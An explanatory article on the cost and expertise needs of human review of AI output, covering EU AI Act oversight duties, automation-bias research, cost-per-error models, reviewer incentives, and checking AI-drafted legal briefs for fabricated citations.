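# Human Review of AI Output in Law, Medicine and Content Moderation: What It Costs and Whether It Needs Experts

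## What human review of AI output is, and why it may need experts

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI system produces. A solicitor reads through a contract that a language model drafted, a radiologist looks at a scan that software marked as normal, and a moderator at a social network reviews a post that a filter removed. Laws, professional rules and company policies rely on this checking to address AI errors. It is usually called a *human in the loop*, though strictly that term means that a person must approve, change or reject the system's output before it takes effect.

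The *reviewer* is the person who checks the AI's output, whatever their job title. A reviewer doesn't have to be a *domain expert*, someone with enough training and practice to do the work unaided to a professional standard. A cardiologist who checks an AI's reading of a heart trace is a reviewer and a domain expert. A clerk, who is paid much less, can check that the same report has the right patient's name without being a domain expert.

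### Approval, monitoring and audit

In the strictest form of human review, a person must approve each output before it is used. For example, an office worker asks a chatbot to draft a reply to a customer's complaint, reads the draft, changes a sentence and sends it. Checking every item takes time, but it gives the worker a chance to catch each error.

Monitoring with power to intervene is a looser form of review. For example, a bank's software automatically blocks suspicious card payments while an employee monitors the blocks. She can release a payment, or turn the filter off if it starts blocking every supermarket purchase in a city. The blocks take effect without her approval, so any mistake she doesn't notice goes uncorrected.

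An audit comes later still. For example, a council might let software issue parking fines and have a supervisor reread one in ten at the end of each month. The same rate is used as an example in *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. An earlier EDPS paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), puts most weight on review just before an output takes effect, because a person can still prevent the harm then. By the time the council's supervisor reads a fine, it has already gone out. Nine fines in ten are never reread, which matters if the software does badly with one particular group. Still, by carefully auditing a random sample, the council can learn how often the software is wrong, and without that number it is hard to judge how well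 any other review is working.

Other labels include human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command, which ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* lists in its summary of the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI. Businesses often use "human in the loop" for all of these kinds of review, including audits, so a company that promises a human in the loop may mean that someone checks a tenth of the output a month later.

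Human review should be judged by its *catch rate*, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects, because a reviewer can be present and still miss many of them. The *cost per error caught* is the review cost per item divided by the product of the AI's error rate and the catch rate. *Nominal review* formally takes place but has little chance of finding an error.

Nominal review is hard to spot from outside. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have been rubber-stamping, but the figure would be the same if the system erred one time in twenty and they overruled it exactly when it was wrong. Telling the two apart would require counting the errors officers caught and missed. The reason to suspect rubber-stamping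 is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence, including one's own judgement. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time in scenarios where they could have checked information that showed the machine was wrong.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, which Annex I covers. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines still treat such a system as high-risk whatever part people play in the decision.

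Article 14 concerns design, so it falls mainly on the *provider*, the company that develops the system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build and supply the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, well enough to notice when it misbehaves;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
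- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- bring the system to a safe stop.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum uses.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

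In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth criticises the Act for not addressing whether overseers will have the skills for the job. This is a slight overstatement, because Article 26 requires "competence", but it doesn't define the term. A deployer could take it to mean a radiologist's qualification or a half-day course on the software. The article also doesn't mention domain expertise or explain how overseers should stay competent. A European standard on human oversight may fill some of the gap, but BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) was still a draft for comment at the end of July. The EDPS checklist is more specific, and includes users "qualified in the relevant domain" and periodic tests of how operators decide without the system. However, it is a self-assessment aid for EU institutions, and the EDPS warns against treating it as a test of legal compliance.

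As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* gives recruitment and critical infrastructure as examples for the 2027 date, and medical devices for the 2028 date. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

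An exemption for older systems extends the delay. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that buys a CV-sifting tool in early 2027 and runs it unchanged may therefore never have to meet the Article 26 duties for it. Few AI tools go long without a redesign, so the exemption may matter less than it seems. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Article 4, on the "AI literacy" of staff, already applies, but the same regulation weakened it. Organisations must take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

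Other rules are already in force. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. According to the World Economic Forum, regulators have made clear that a token review doesn't satisfy it, and that the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. Lawyers' professional duties and the appeal rules for online platforms add further requirements.

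### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that overseers will lose the competence such rules call for dates back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discussed process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the work they know how to automate, which is mostly the routine part, and leave the human operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

Taking over from automatic controls requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After years of watching the automatic controls, the expert may have become a novice again. Because operators take over when the plant is malfunctioning, they need more skill than usual, but lack of practice has left them with less.

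Knowledge also fades without use. People recall quickly what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that working knowledge of a plant develops only through use and feedback on whether an action worked. People mostly forget classroom teaching that they don't practise. The people minding automated plants in 1983 had once run plants by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have.

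Watching is no easier than taking over. Even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when they fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator can't properly check the computer's decisions, because the company installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator does. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

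Bainbridge's remedies were to give operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. The most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is the standard illustration. According to Hallsworth, the autopilot failed and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, where they put the aircraft into a stall and misread their instruments. One accident with several causes proves little by itself. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three domains, provides broader support. It found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained.

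Only some of this applies to a lawyer reviewing a draft contract. She doesn't have to respond within seconds, and Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching for rare signals, not reading. The point about knowledge is more applicable, and possibly stronger here. Hallsworth observes that handloom weavers who moved to power looms could still judge cloth well, because the loom replaced their handwork but left the judging to them. Generative AI takes over much of the judging too. It also produces fluent, well-hedged explanations, which may reassure a reviewer who would have distrusted a bare number. This argument rests on an analogy and needs measurements to support it.

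### Three claims to test

The World Economic Forum piece applies the same reasoning to AI and concludes that better systems can make oversight weaker, because the AI now does the practice that kept the overseer competent. The conclusion depends on three claims, any of which could turn out false:

1. Effective review needs domain expertise.
2. That expertise needs practice which AI removes.
3. Employers will not replace the practice unprompted.

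Human review uses up the expertise it depends on only if all three claims hold. If people without that expertise can review AI output, its decline may still be a loss, but review will continue. If reviewing provides enough practice to maintain expertise, nobody has to pay for more.

Whether review needs an expert surely depends on the task. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether it shows an offence. For a system that looks for disease in MRI scans, it says that perhaps only someone who knows radiology could provide effective oversight. Trials would count against the claim that review needs experts if non-experts with a checklist or good source links caught as many serious errors as experts did, or if the experts caught very few. The second result has become plausible. The World Economic Forum puts human experts at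 roughly 65% on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, and the leading 2026 model at roughly 94%. An expert who would get a third of the answers wrong may be a poor judge of the few that the model misses, although checking an argument can be easier than producing it.

Expertise may also not help if reviewers have the wrong incentives. The EDPS describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

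The claim about practice depends on *unaided performance*, meaning how well a person does the task without AI. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because the AI now does the work that kept it up. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a colonoscopy study in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work through which people learn it. Researchers can compare a senior doctor with her own earlier results, but a trainee has none, so they have to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it.

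The claim would be weaker if people performed just as well without AI after years of using it, or if trainees learned as much from correcting AI drafts as from writing their own. It would also be weaker if people lost a skill but still caught the same share of errors, since drafting a clause and spotting a bad one may be different abilities. Trainees also risk missing *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn by working beside experts. Matt Beane, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, warns in the Communications of the ACM article that AI can cut younger workers off from that kind of collaboration.

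The claim about employers is economic. Professions have long relied on *training work*, routine work that earns money while teaching juniors to become experts. Once AI does the routine work, teaching juniors becomes an expense with no income to offset it, and the newly trained expert can leave for a competitor. If firms kept hiring and teaching juniors, or set aside working hours without AI, with no regulator or client pushing them to, that would be evidence against the claim. Pilots' regular practice without the autopilot is not such evidence, because it is required. A fall in junior hiring would not prove the claim either, since firms cut junior posts for many reasons unrelated to AI.

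## Working out what a review costs

Most of the cost of a review is the reviewer's time. Suppose a reviewer costs her employer $120 an hour and takes three minutes to check an item. Each check costs $6 whether or not the AI made a mistake, so most of the money is usually spent checking output that had no mistakes.

Other costs are easier to overlook. The reviewer has to correct the errors she finds. She will also raise some false alarms, changing or querying output that was right, and someone then has to undo the change or answer the query. Items wait until she gets to them, which matters far more for a stroke patient's brain scan than for a monthly report. She will also miss some errors, and these do as much damage as they would have without a review.

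### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *q* the catch rate, and *L* the average loss from an error that gets through. The review cost per item, *C*, is the sum of:

- the wage times the checking time;
- *p* × *q* × the cost of correcting an error;
- (1 − *p*) × the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly questions × the cost of a false alarm;
- the cost of the delay.

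Without a review, the organisation expects to lose *p* × *L* on each item. With one, it pays *C* and still loses *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* on the errors that the reviewer misses. The review is therefore worth having when:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *p* × *q* leaves *L* on one side and the cost per error caught on the other. So a review is worth doing when an error would cost more than catching one does.

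The figures in this table are invented for illustration. They count only checking time, at $6 an item.

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Errors caught per 1,000 items | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 60 | $100 |
| 1% | 60% | 6 | $1,000 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 | $2,000 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, each error caught costs ten times as much, because the reviewer must read ten times as many items to come across one. If her attention slips and she catches half as many of the errors she reads, the cost per error caught also doubles.

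The smaller costs don't change these figures much. Suppose it takes ten minutes to correct an error or sort out a false alarm, and the reviewer wrongly questions 2% of correct outputs. The cost per error caught rises from $100 to $126 at a 10% error rate, and from $1,000 to about $1,086 at a 1% error rate. False alarms can still be a nuisance. At the 1% rate, the reviewer raises about 20 for every six errors she catches, so colleagues who hear from her will usually find that the AI was right. Delay can matter more, because it affects every item. If holding up an item costs $1, the cost per error caught rises by another $167 at the 1% rate.

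Better AI still saves money. If each error costs $500, the errors in a thousand unreviewed items cost $50,000 at a 10% error rate and $5,000 at 1%. At the 10% rate, reviewing every item cuts the total cost to $26,000, including the errors reviewers miss. At the 1% rate, it raises the total from $5,000 to $8,000, so the company should stop reviewing every item. If each error costs $5,000, the company should keep reviewing every item even at the 1% rate, because review cuts the total from $50,000 to $26,000.

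An organisation can apply this test without knowing the error rate or the catch rate, because only their product matters, and it can calculate that from its log of genuine corrections. Six corrections per thousand items could mean a 1% error rate and a 60% catch rate, or a 2% error rate and a 30% catch rate. Each catch costs $1,000 in both cases, but the reviewer misses four errors in the first and 14 in the second. The log doesn't show which case applies, so the organisation needs an audit or a test with planted errors to find out.

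*L* should include only the loss from errors that the reviewer catches. If she fixes the spelling but misses the invented facts, the review prevents only the loss from the spelling mistakes.

### When AI plus review beats doing the work by hand

A review can pass the first test and still waste money if the work would have cost less without AI. Using AI saves time only if checking and correcting its output takes less time than doing the work. Suppose a memo takes an hour to write. If checking an AI draft takes 25 minutes, and one draft in three needs an hour of rewriting, the average is 45 minutes per memo and the AI saves time. If the checker has to read every cited source and takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 70 minutes, and writing the memo without AI would have been faster.

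This comparison assumes that both methods leave about the same number of errors. A slower method may be worth it if it leaves fewer errors.

Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, measured both time and accuracy. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York keep a database of patients with bowel disease, and junior doctors fill it in by reading medical records. Patients in the study had a median of 279 notes. Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each processed the records of ten patients by hand and ten with help from a language model. The model proposed values, such as the date of diagnosis, and the software showed each one with the passage it came from, for the reviewer to accept or correct.

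The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes by hand to 3.6 minutes with AI and checking. Accuracy rose from 68% to 89%, measured against an experienced clinician's answers. The reviewers saved a lot of time on facts that are slow to find but quick to confirm, such as the date of diagnosis, which took about 65 seconds by hand and 13 seconds with AI. The time for smoking history did not differ significantly. Accuracy improved most for facts scattered over many notes, probably because people searching by hand stop when they find a plausible answer.

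This is a clear pass, but the study was small, with only four reviewers and one clinician's answers as the standard. The 3.6-minute check was also incomplete, because reviewers saw nothing to correct when the model missed a value. In a separate benchmark, the model found nothing for three of the twelve kinds of information tested, although the records contained them. Looking for omissions would have taken longer. Neuse and colleagues also report the accuracy of the final entries rather than the share of the model's errors that reviewers corrected, so their results can't show whether the checking itself was worth the money.

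They didn't work out the total cost either, which would include computers, engineers and maintenance. They estimate a typical saving of 5.27 minutes per patient. At the illustrative $120 an hour, that is about $10.50 per patient, or about $18,000 for all 1,716 patients in the database. That could perhaps cover the cost of setting up the system at a hospital with spare computing power. It would not cover hiring an engineer for six months, unless the hospital used the system for other databases too.

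People are poor at judging whether they have passed this test. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They were 19% slower, and afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them time. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about how today's tools perform. But the developers' mistaken belief is a good reason to time the work instead of asking people how long it took.

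It also matters whose time the AI saves. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, a commentary by Tate and Yang that draws on a panel discussion with people from industry, describes staff who generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and send it to an expert, who spends hours correcting it. Tate and Yang estimate that the drafter used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now roughly swapped. They didn't measure this, and the total time may still have fallen. But an expert's hours cost more, so when different people draft and check a report, the comparison should be in money. For example, ten hours from a junior at $40 an hour cost less than four hours from an expert at $120.

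### Paying reviewers to stay alert

The catch rate, treated as fixed so far, depends on how hard the reviewer tries. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that as AI improves, it becomes more expensive to pay reviewers to try hard. They call this the human–AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) restate the result and prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

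An employer can see a reviewer's results but not her effort. Suppose the employer offers her a bonus for every item that turns out to be right, and that careful checking catches 60% of errors but takes $1 worth more effort per item than approving everything unread. At a 10% error rate, careful checking raises her chance of earning the bonus by six percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $17 to make checking worth the effort. At a 1% error rate, checking raises her chance by only 0.6 points, so the bonus has to be at least $167. The employer also has to pay it on nearly every item, because the AI gets nearly every item right without her help.

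Yin and colleagues prove that if the reviewer is indifferent to risk, her expected pay under bonuses of this kind must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Checking a random sample of her work doesn't solve the problem, because the AI is usually right on the sample too. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a whole batch with no mistakes, might be cheaper. The minimum they prove for these schemes grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*, but it still has no upper limit.

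Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of items and pay a bonus for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. If 5% of the items contain a planted error, a bonus of about $33 is enough to justify the $1 of effort, and it costs the employer an average of $1 an item. That cost stays the same however good the AI becomes. It excludes the work of making the planted errors, which have to look real, and of removing any that the reviewer misses. They tested the scheme on survey and protein data with simulated reviewers, so how real people would respond is still unknown.

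The theory also leaves out much of what motivates reviewers. A doctor on a salary doesn't get a bonus for each correct item, and she may check carefully because she cares about her patients. In the model of Yin and colleagues, pay can't fall below zero, so it excludes fines and the loss of a licence. A penalty for each missed error would have to be as large as the bonus to have the same effect, but the reviewer would rarely incur it. Penalties are therefore much cheaper for the employer than bonuses, provided that someone eventually discovers the errors.

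Some evidence from real workplaces suggests that people try less hard when the AI is better. In an earlier field experiment, described in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. According to the abstract, recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse AI. The recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on each CV and were less likely to simply accept the recommendation. The experiment didn't test whether paying people more would bring the effort back.

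Reviewers are sometimes right to put in less effort. Qi and Wang model a worker who divides limited time between checking each project carefully and completing more projects. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, better AI always raises total output, because she checks less and gets more done. If she overrates the AI, she checks too little, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total output. This suggests that employers should worry more about reviewers trusting the AI too much than about falling effort, and that telling reviewers the AI's measured error rate may do more good than a bonus.

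A summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists what a company might rationally do if vigilance costs too much. It could delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. A less drastic option is to make checking easier, which in the cost model reduces both the minutes per item and the effort the employer has to pay for. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes.

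The Wharton summary also recommends AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, which can greatly reduce the cost of review. Suppose the AI has a 1% error rate overall, but 80% of its errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the items, giving that tenth an error rate of 8%. At $6 a check and a 60% catch rate, each error caught in that tenth costs $125, compared with $1,000 across all items and about $4,500 in the other nine-tenths.

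### When errors take years to appear

Counting minutes works best when somebody soon finds out whether an output was right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose a different formula for work where that takes longer:

cost of verifying = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn whether the output was right. It is milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from compiling and years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count the delay as a cost because whoever approves the output is responsible for it throughout the delay, even if reading it took ten minutes. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting.

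Experienced people also earn more, so whether an expert or a novice is cheaper depends on whether wages rise faster than experience. Catalini and colleagues write the wage as a constant times experience raised to the power ζ (zeta). If ζ is greater than 1, the cost of verifying rises with experience. For example, with ζ at 1.5, someone with four times the experience earns eight times as much but needs a quarter of the time, so her check costs twice as much. With ζ at 0.5, she earns only twice as much, and her check costs half as much. They don't estimate ζ from data, so their warning that expert checking may become unaffordable is a possibility, not a forecast. They also argue that AI will remove the junior work that builds experience, which would make verification more expensive over time.

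The formula gives the cost of a check but not the share of errors it catches, which is a serious omission. Suppose an expert's check costs $12 and catches 90% of errors, while a novice's costs $6 and catches 30%. At a 1% error rate, the expert costs about $1,333 per error caught and the novice $2,000. A manager who used the formula alone would hire the novice, even though the expert costs a third less per error caught. These numbers are invented, and whether experts catch more errors varies from task to task.

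A long delay also makes the catch rate hard to measure. If the errors in this year's contracts won't come to light until 2035, nobody can say today how many the reviewers missed. A firm could pay for a nominal review for years without any sign that it wasn't working.

### When firms skip the review

Catalini and colleagues assume that each task has a verification budget, the most the firm will spend on checking it. If the AI does the task cheaply but checking costs more than the budget, the firm may use the output unchecked rather than go back to human workers.

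This can be sensible. In the earlier example, a company whose errors cost $500 each was right to stop paying $1,000 to catch one. But when other people bear part of the loss, a firm may skip reviews that are worthwhile for society. Suppose an error does $5,000 of damage, the firm pays a tenth of that, and catching the error costs $1,000. Review would save society a net $4,000 per error caught, but the firm would spend $1,000 to save itself $500, so it skips the review. Review would save the firm money only if it had to bear more than a fifth of the damage.

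How much of the damage a firm bears depends on the law, its contracts and whether anyone traces the damage back to it. Catalini and colleagues expect expert checking to survive where failure is expensive for the firm, as in healthcare and finance, and to disappear where the harm is spread thinly or enforcement is weak. They add that firms spend too little on checking partly because it also helps their competitors, for instance by producing tools and precedents that anyone can use.

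Contracts can shift the losses from AI errors away from the company best placed to prevent them. In 2025 the National Law Review reported that only 17% of AI vendors' contracts included a warranty that the product complies with regulations, and that vendors often cap their liability at about a year's fees. A retailer that uses a biased hiring tool may therefore have to pay for the discrimination without being able to recover the money from the vendor. The retailer then has a reason to check the tool's output, but the vendor, which knows the tool better, has less reason to fix it.

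One remedy is to make the firms that operate AI systems liable. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) find that this can be desirable only if it induces the firms to monitor the systems, and that the best liability rules may change as the technology develops. Based on the cost model, one reason may be that catching each error costs more as the error rate falls. A penalty large enough to keep people checking at a 10% error rate may therefore be too small at 1%.

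### Whether sanctions keep lawyers checking

Lawyers are personally answerable for what they file, and *Unlimited Liability*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, notes that liability is particularly acute in professions where people have personal legal obligations to their clients. Cao (2026) claims in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* that sanctions have preserved checking in law, and that attorneys now check AI-generated briefs before filing them. Cao's condition for checking resembles the first test above. People check if their ability to detect bad work, multiplied by what is at stake, is at least as great as the cost of checking, and sanctions raise the stakes.

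The theory is plausible, but Cao supports the claim about law with just two court documents from 2023. In one, a New York court punished lawyers for citing cases that an AI had made up. In the other, a Pennsylvania court ordered lawyers to disclose their use of AI. Neither document shows how many lawyers check their briefs, or whether more do so than before.

Cao contrasts law with scientific publishing, where checking seems to have broken down. Of 300 papers examined from the submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, at least 50 had fabricated citations. Three to five experts had reviewed each of these papers without noticing. The reviewers faced no penalty for missing the fabrications, which fits Cao's account. But peer reviewers check other people's work. Lawyers are answerable for their own filings, so they are more like the researchers who submitted the papers,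 and those researchers didn't check even though they had reputations to lose.

Sanctions also work only for errors that someone is likely to discover. Suppose that looking up every case in a brief takes half an hour and costs $60, that 5% of AI-drafted briefs contain a made-up case, and that the check catches 90% of these. The check is worthwhile for the lawyer if each made-up case that slips through would cost her more than about $1,333. If the court or the other side spots half of them, a penalty of about $2,700 is enough. Misreadings of real cases are harder to spot. If the chance of discovery is one in fifty, the penalty would have to be about $67,000, even if the check cost no more and caught just as many. So sanctions could plausibly lead lawyers to confirm that their cases exist but not to read them properly.

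## Reviewing AI work in law

The quickest check an AI-drafted brief needs is confirming that the cases it cites exist. A brief is a lawyer's written argument to a court, and it relies mainly on earlier court decisions. This table gives rough estimates of how long each check would take for an AI-drafted brief that cites 30 cases and includes 20 quotations from them.

| Check | Who can do it | Rough time |
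|---|---|---|
| Does each case exist? | Anyone with a legal database | 30 minutes |
| Is each quotation exact, and on the page cited? | A careful paralegal | 40 minutes |
| Does each case support the point? | A lawyer | 6 hours |
| Is each case still good law? | A paralegal runs the search, a lawyer interprets the warnings | 30 minutes, plus 50 for the lawyer |
| What is missing? | A lawyer who knows the field | 4 hours or more |

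The whole review takes about 12.5 hours, nearly 11 of which require a lawyer. It costs $1,500 at the illustrative rate of $120 an hour and would cost much more at most lawyers' rates.

### The five checks

To confirm that a case exists, the reviewer types its citation (the volume and page where the decision appears) into a database and checks whether the right name comes up. But databases are incomplete. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) collected 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and CourtListener, a free archive of US decisions, had no match for about 10% of them. If a citation has no match there, the case may be fake or just missing from the archive, and the reviewer often needs a paid database to tell which.

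Fake citations are still common enough to justify looking up every case. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best GPT-4o version of 2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. At 6.57%, a brief with 30 citations would contain two false ones on average. If errors are independent, the chance that such a brief contains at least one is about 87%, and at 1.23% it is still about 31%. Newer models may do better, but the rise after 2024 is a reason not to assume so.

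Checking a few citations is a poor substitute for checking them all. If two of the 30 are false and the reviewer looks up ten at random, she misses both 44% of the time. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that a long run of correct output can lead a lawyer to relax just before a fabrication appears. They derive this from a highly simplified model of one component of a language model, so the chance of missing false citations in a sample is the better reason to check every one.

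To check a quotation, a reviewer opens the decision and searches for the words. A paralegal can do this well, though free copies often lack the printed page numbers needed to confirm the cited page.

It is harder to check whether a case supports the point. The reviewer has to read the relevant passage and enough around it to know whether the court decided the issue or only mentioned it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist and deleted the quotation marks, but his description of the cases was still wrong. The cases were real, so looking them up would not have revealed the error. His firm already had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. He had to pay a $2,500 penalty himself.

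Later courts can overrule a decision, so someone also has to check whether it is still good law. Paid databases include a *citator*, a tool that lists later decisions and flags negative ones. According to Liu and colleagues, free databases lack this information. A paralegal can run the search, but a lawyer has to interpret the warnings, because a later court may have rejected only a part of the decision that the brief doesn't rely on.

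Nothing in the draft points to a case that the AI left out. One New York judge has complained of AI-generated filings that ignore controlling decisions from the state's appeal courts. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that the only way to find such omissions is to redo the research. This slightly overstates the difficulty, since a specialist may notice at once that the leading case is missing. A reviewer from another field can't do this, so domain expertise saves more time on this check than on any other.

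A brief also makes factual claims, and reviewers can find errors in them only by comparing the draft with the evidence. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony for an appeal. A reviewer who checked only the filing's citations could have missed the invented testimony.

### What automated citation checkers catch

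Software can take over some of this work. In June 2026 Liu and colleagues released LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short passages for testing citation checkers. They took 1,000 passages from the older appeal briefs and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were AI-written statements of what a case had decided. They checked these by hand and found that 258 were wrong. They then tested several AI systems, which had access to CourtListener and web search, on 390 of the passages.

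The table gives catch rates for GPT-5, which ran in the researchers' own software, and for Claude Code, a commercial AI agent, which used the Opus 4.8 model.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case misdescribed | 83.2% | 66.4% |
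| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Share of flags that were real errors | 40.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 caught more errors, but most of its flags were false alarms. Real briefs probably contain fewer errors than these passages did, which would make an even larger share of the flags false. Some false alarms came from gaps in the CourtListener archive. Of 132 genuine citations that couldn't be found there, GPT-5 flagged 25% as fake, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 65.9%. The software also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

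Full briefs would be harder to check than these passages. GPT-5 ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of the passages, even though a typical passage had only two citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. The planted misdescriptions were also probably easier to spot than many real ones, because they changed what a case had decided, whereas lawyers and AI systems often only overstate it. The benchmark didn't test for omissions.

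For the 30-case brief, good checking software could cut the first two checks from 70 minutes to perhaps ten, saving an hour out of 12 and a half. It would save more time if the lawyer read only the cases it flags, but on these results she would miss about one misdescribed case in six. That may be acceptable in an internal note but is hard to defend in a court filing.

### How much checking lawyers owe, and what they may bill

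The main American guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in 2024. It is advisory, but state bars and courts draw on it. Under the opinion, a lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of an AI tool's "capabilities and limitations" and must verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. She may check less if earlier testing gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". For example, a lawyer who has checked an AI tool's summaries against a small set of contracts and found them accurate may not need to reread every contract in a larger set.

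Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, including time spent checking the AI's output. If a lawyer takes 15 minutes to enter the facts and two hours to review the draft, she may bill for two and a quarter hours, however long the brief would have taken her to write herself. She generally can't charge a client for learning to use the tool. The ABA warns that if she charges a fixed fee and AI makes the work much faster, keeping the same fee may be unreasonable.

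The guidance on fixed fees has drawn objections. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, published by the legal research company Thomson Reuters, accepts the limits on hourly billing but calls those on fixed fees "potentially troubling". LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes much of the opinion but says it "misfires" on fees. A fixed fee normally lets a lawyer keep what she saves by working faster, so a duty to hand back the saving weakens her reason to adopt AI.

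The fee structure also affects how carefully lawyers check. Under hourly billing, the client pays for the review, so the firm has little reason to skimp unless the client disputes the bill. Under a fixed fee, each hour of checking reduces the firm's profit. Clients who push for fixed fees to share in the savings from AI may therefore want to specify which checks the fee covers.

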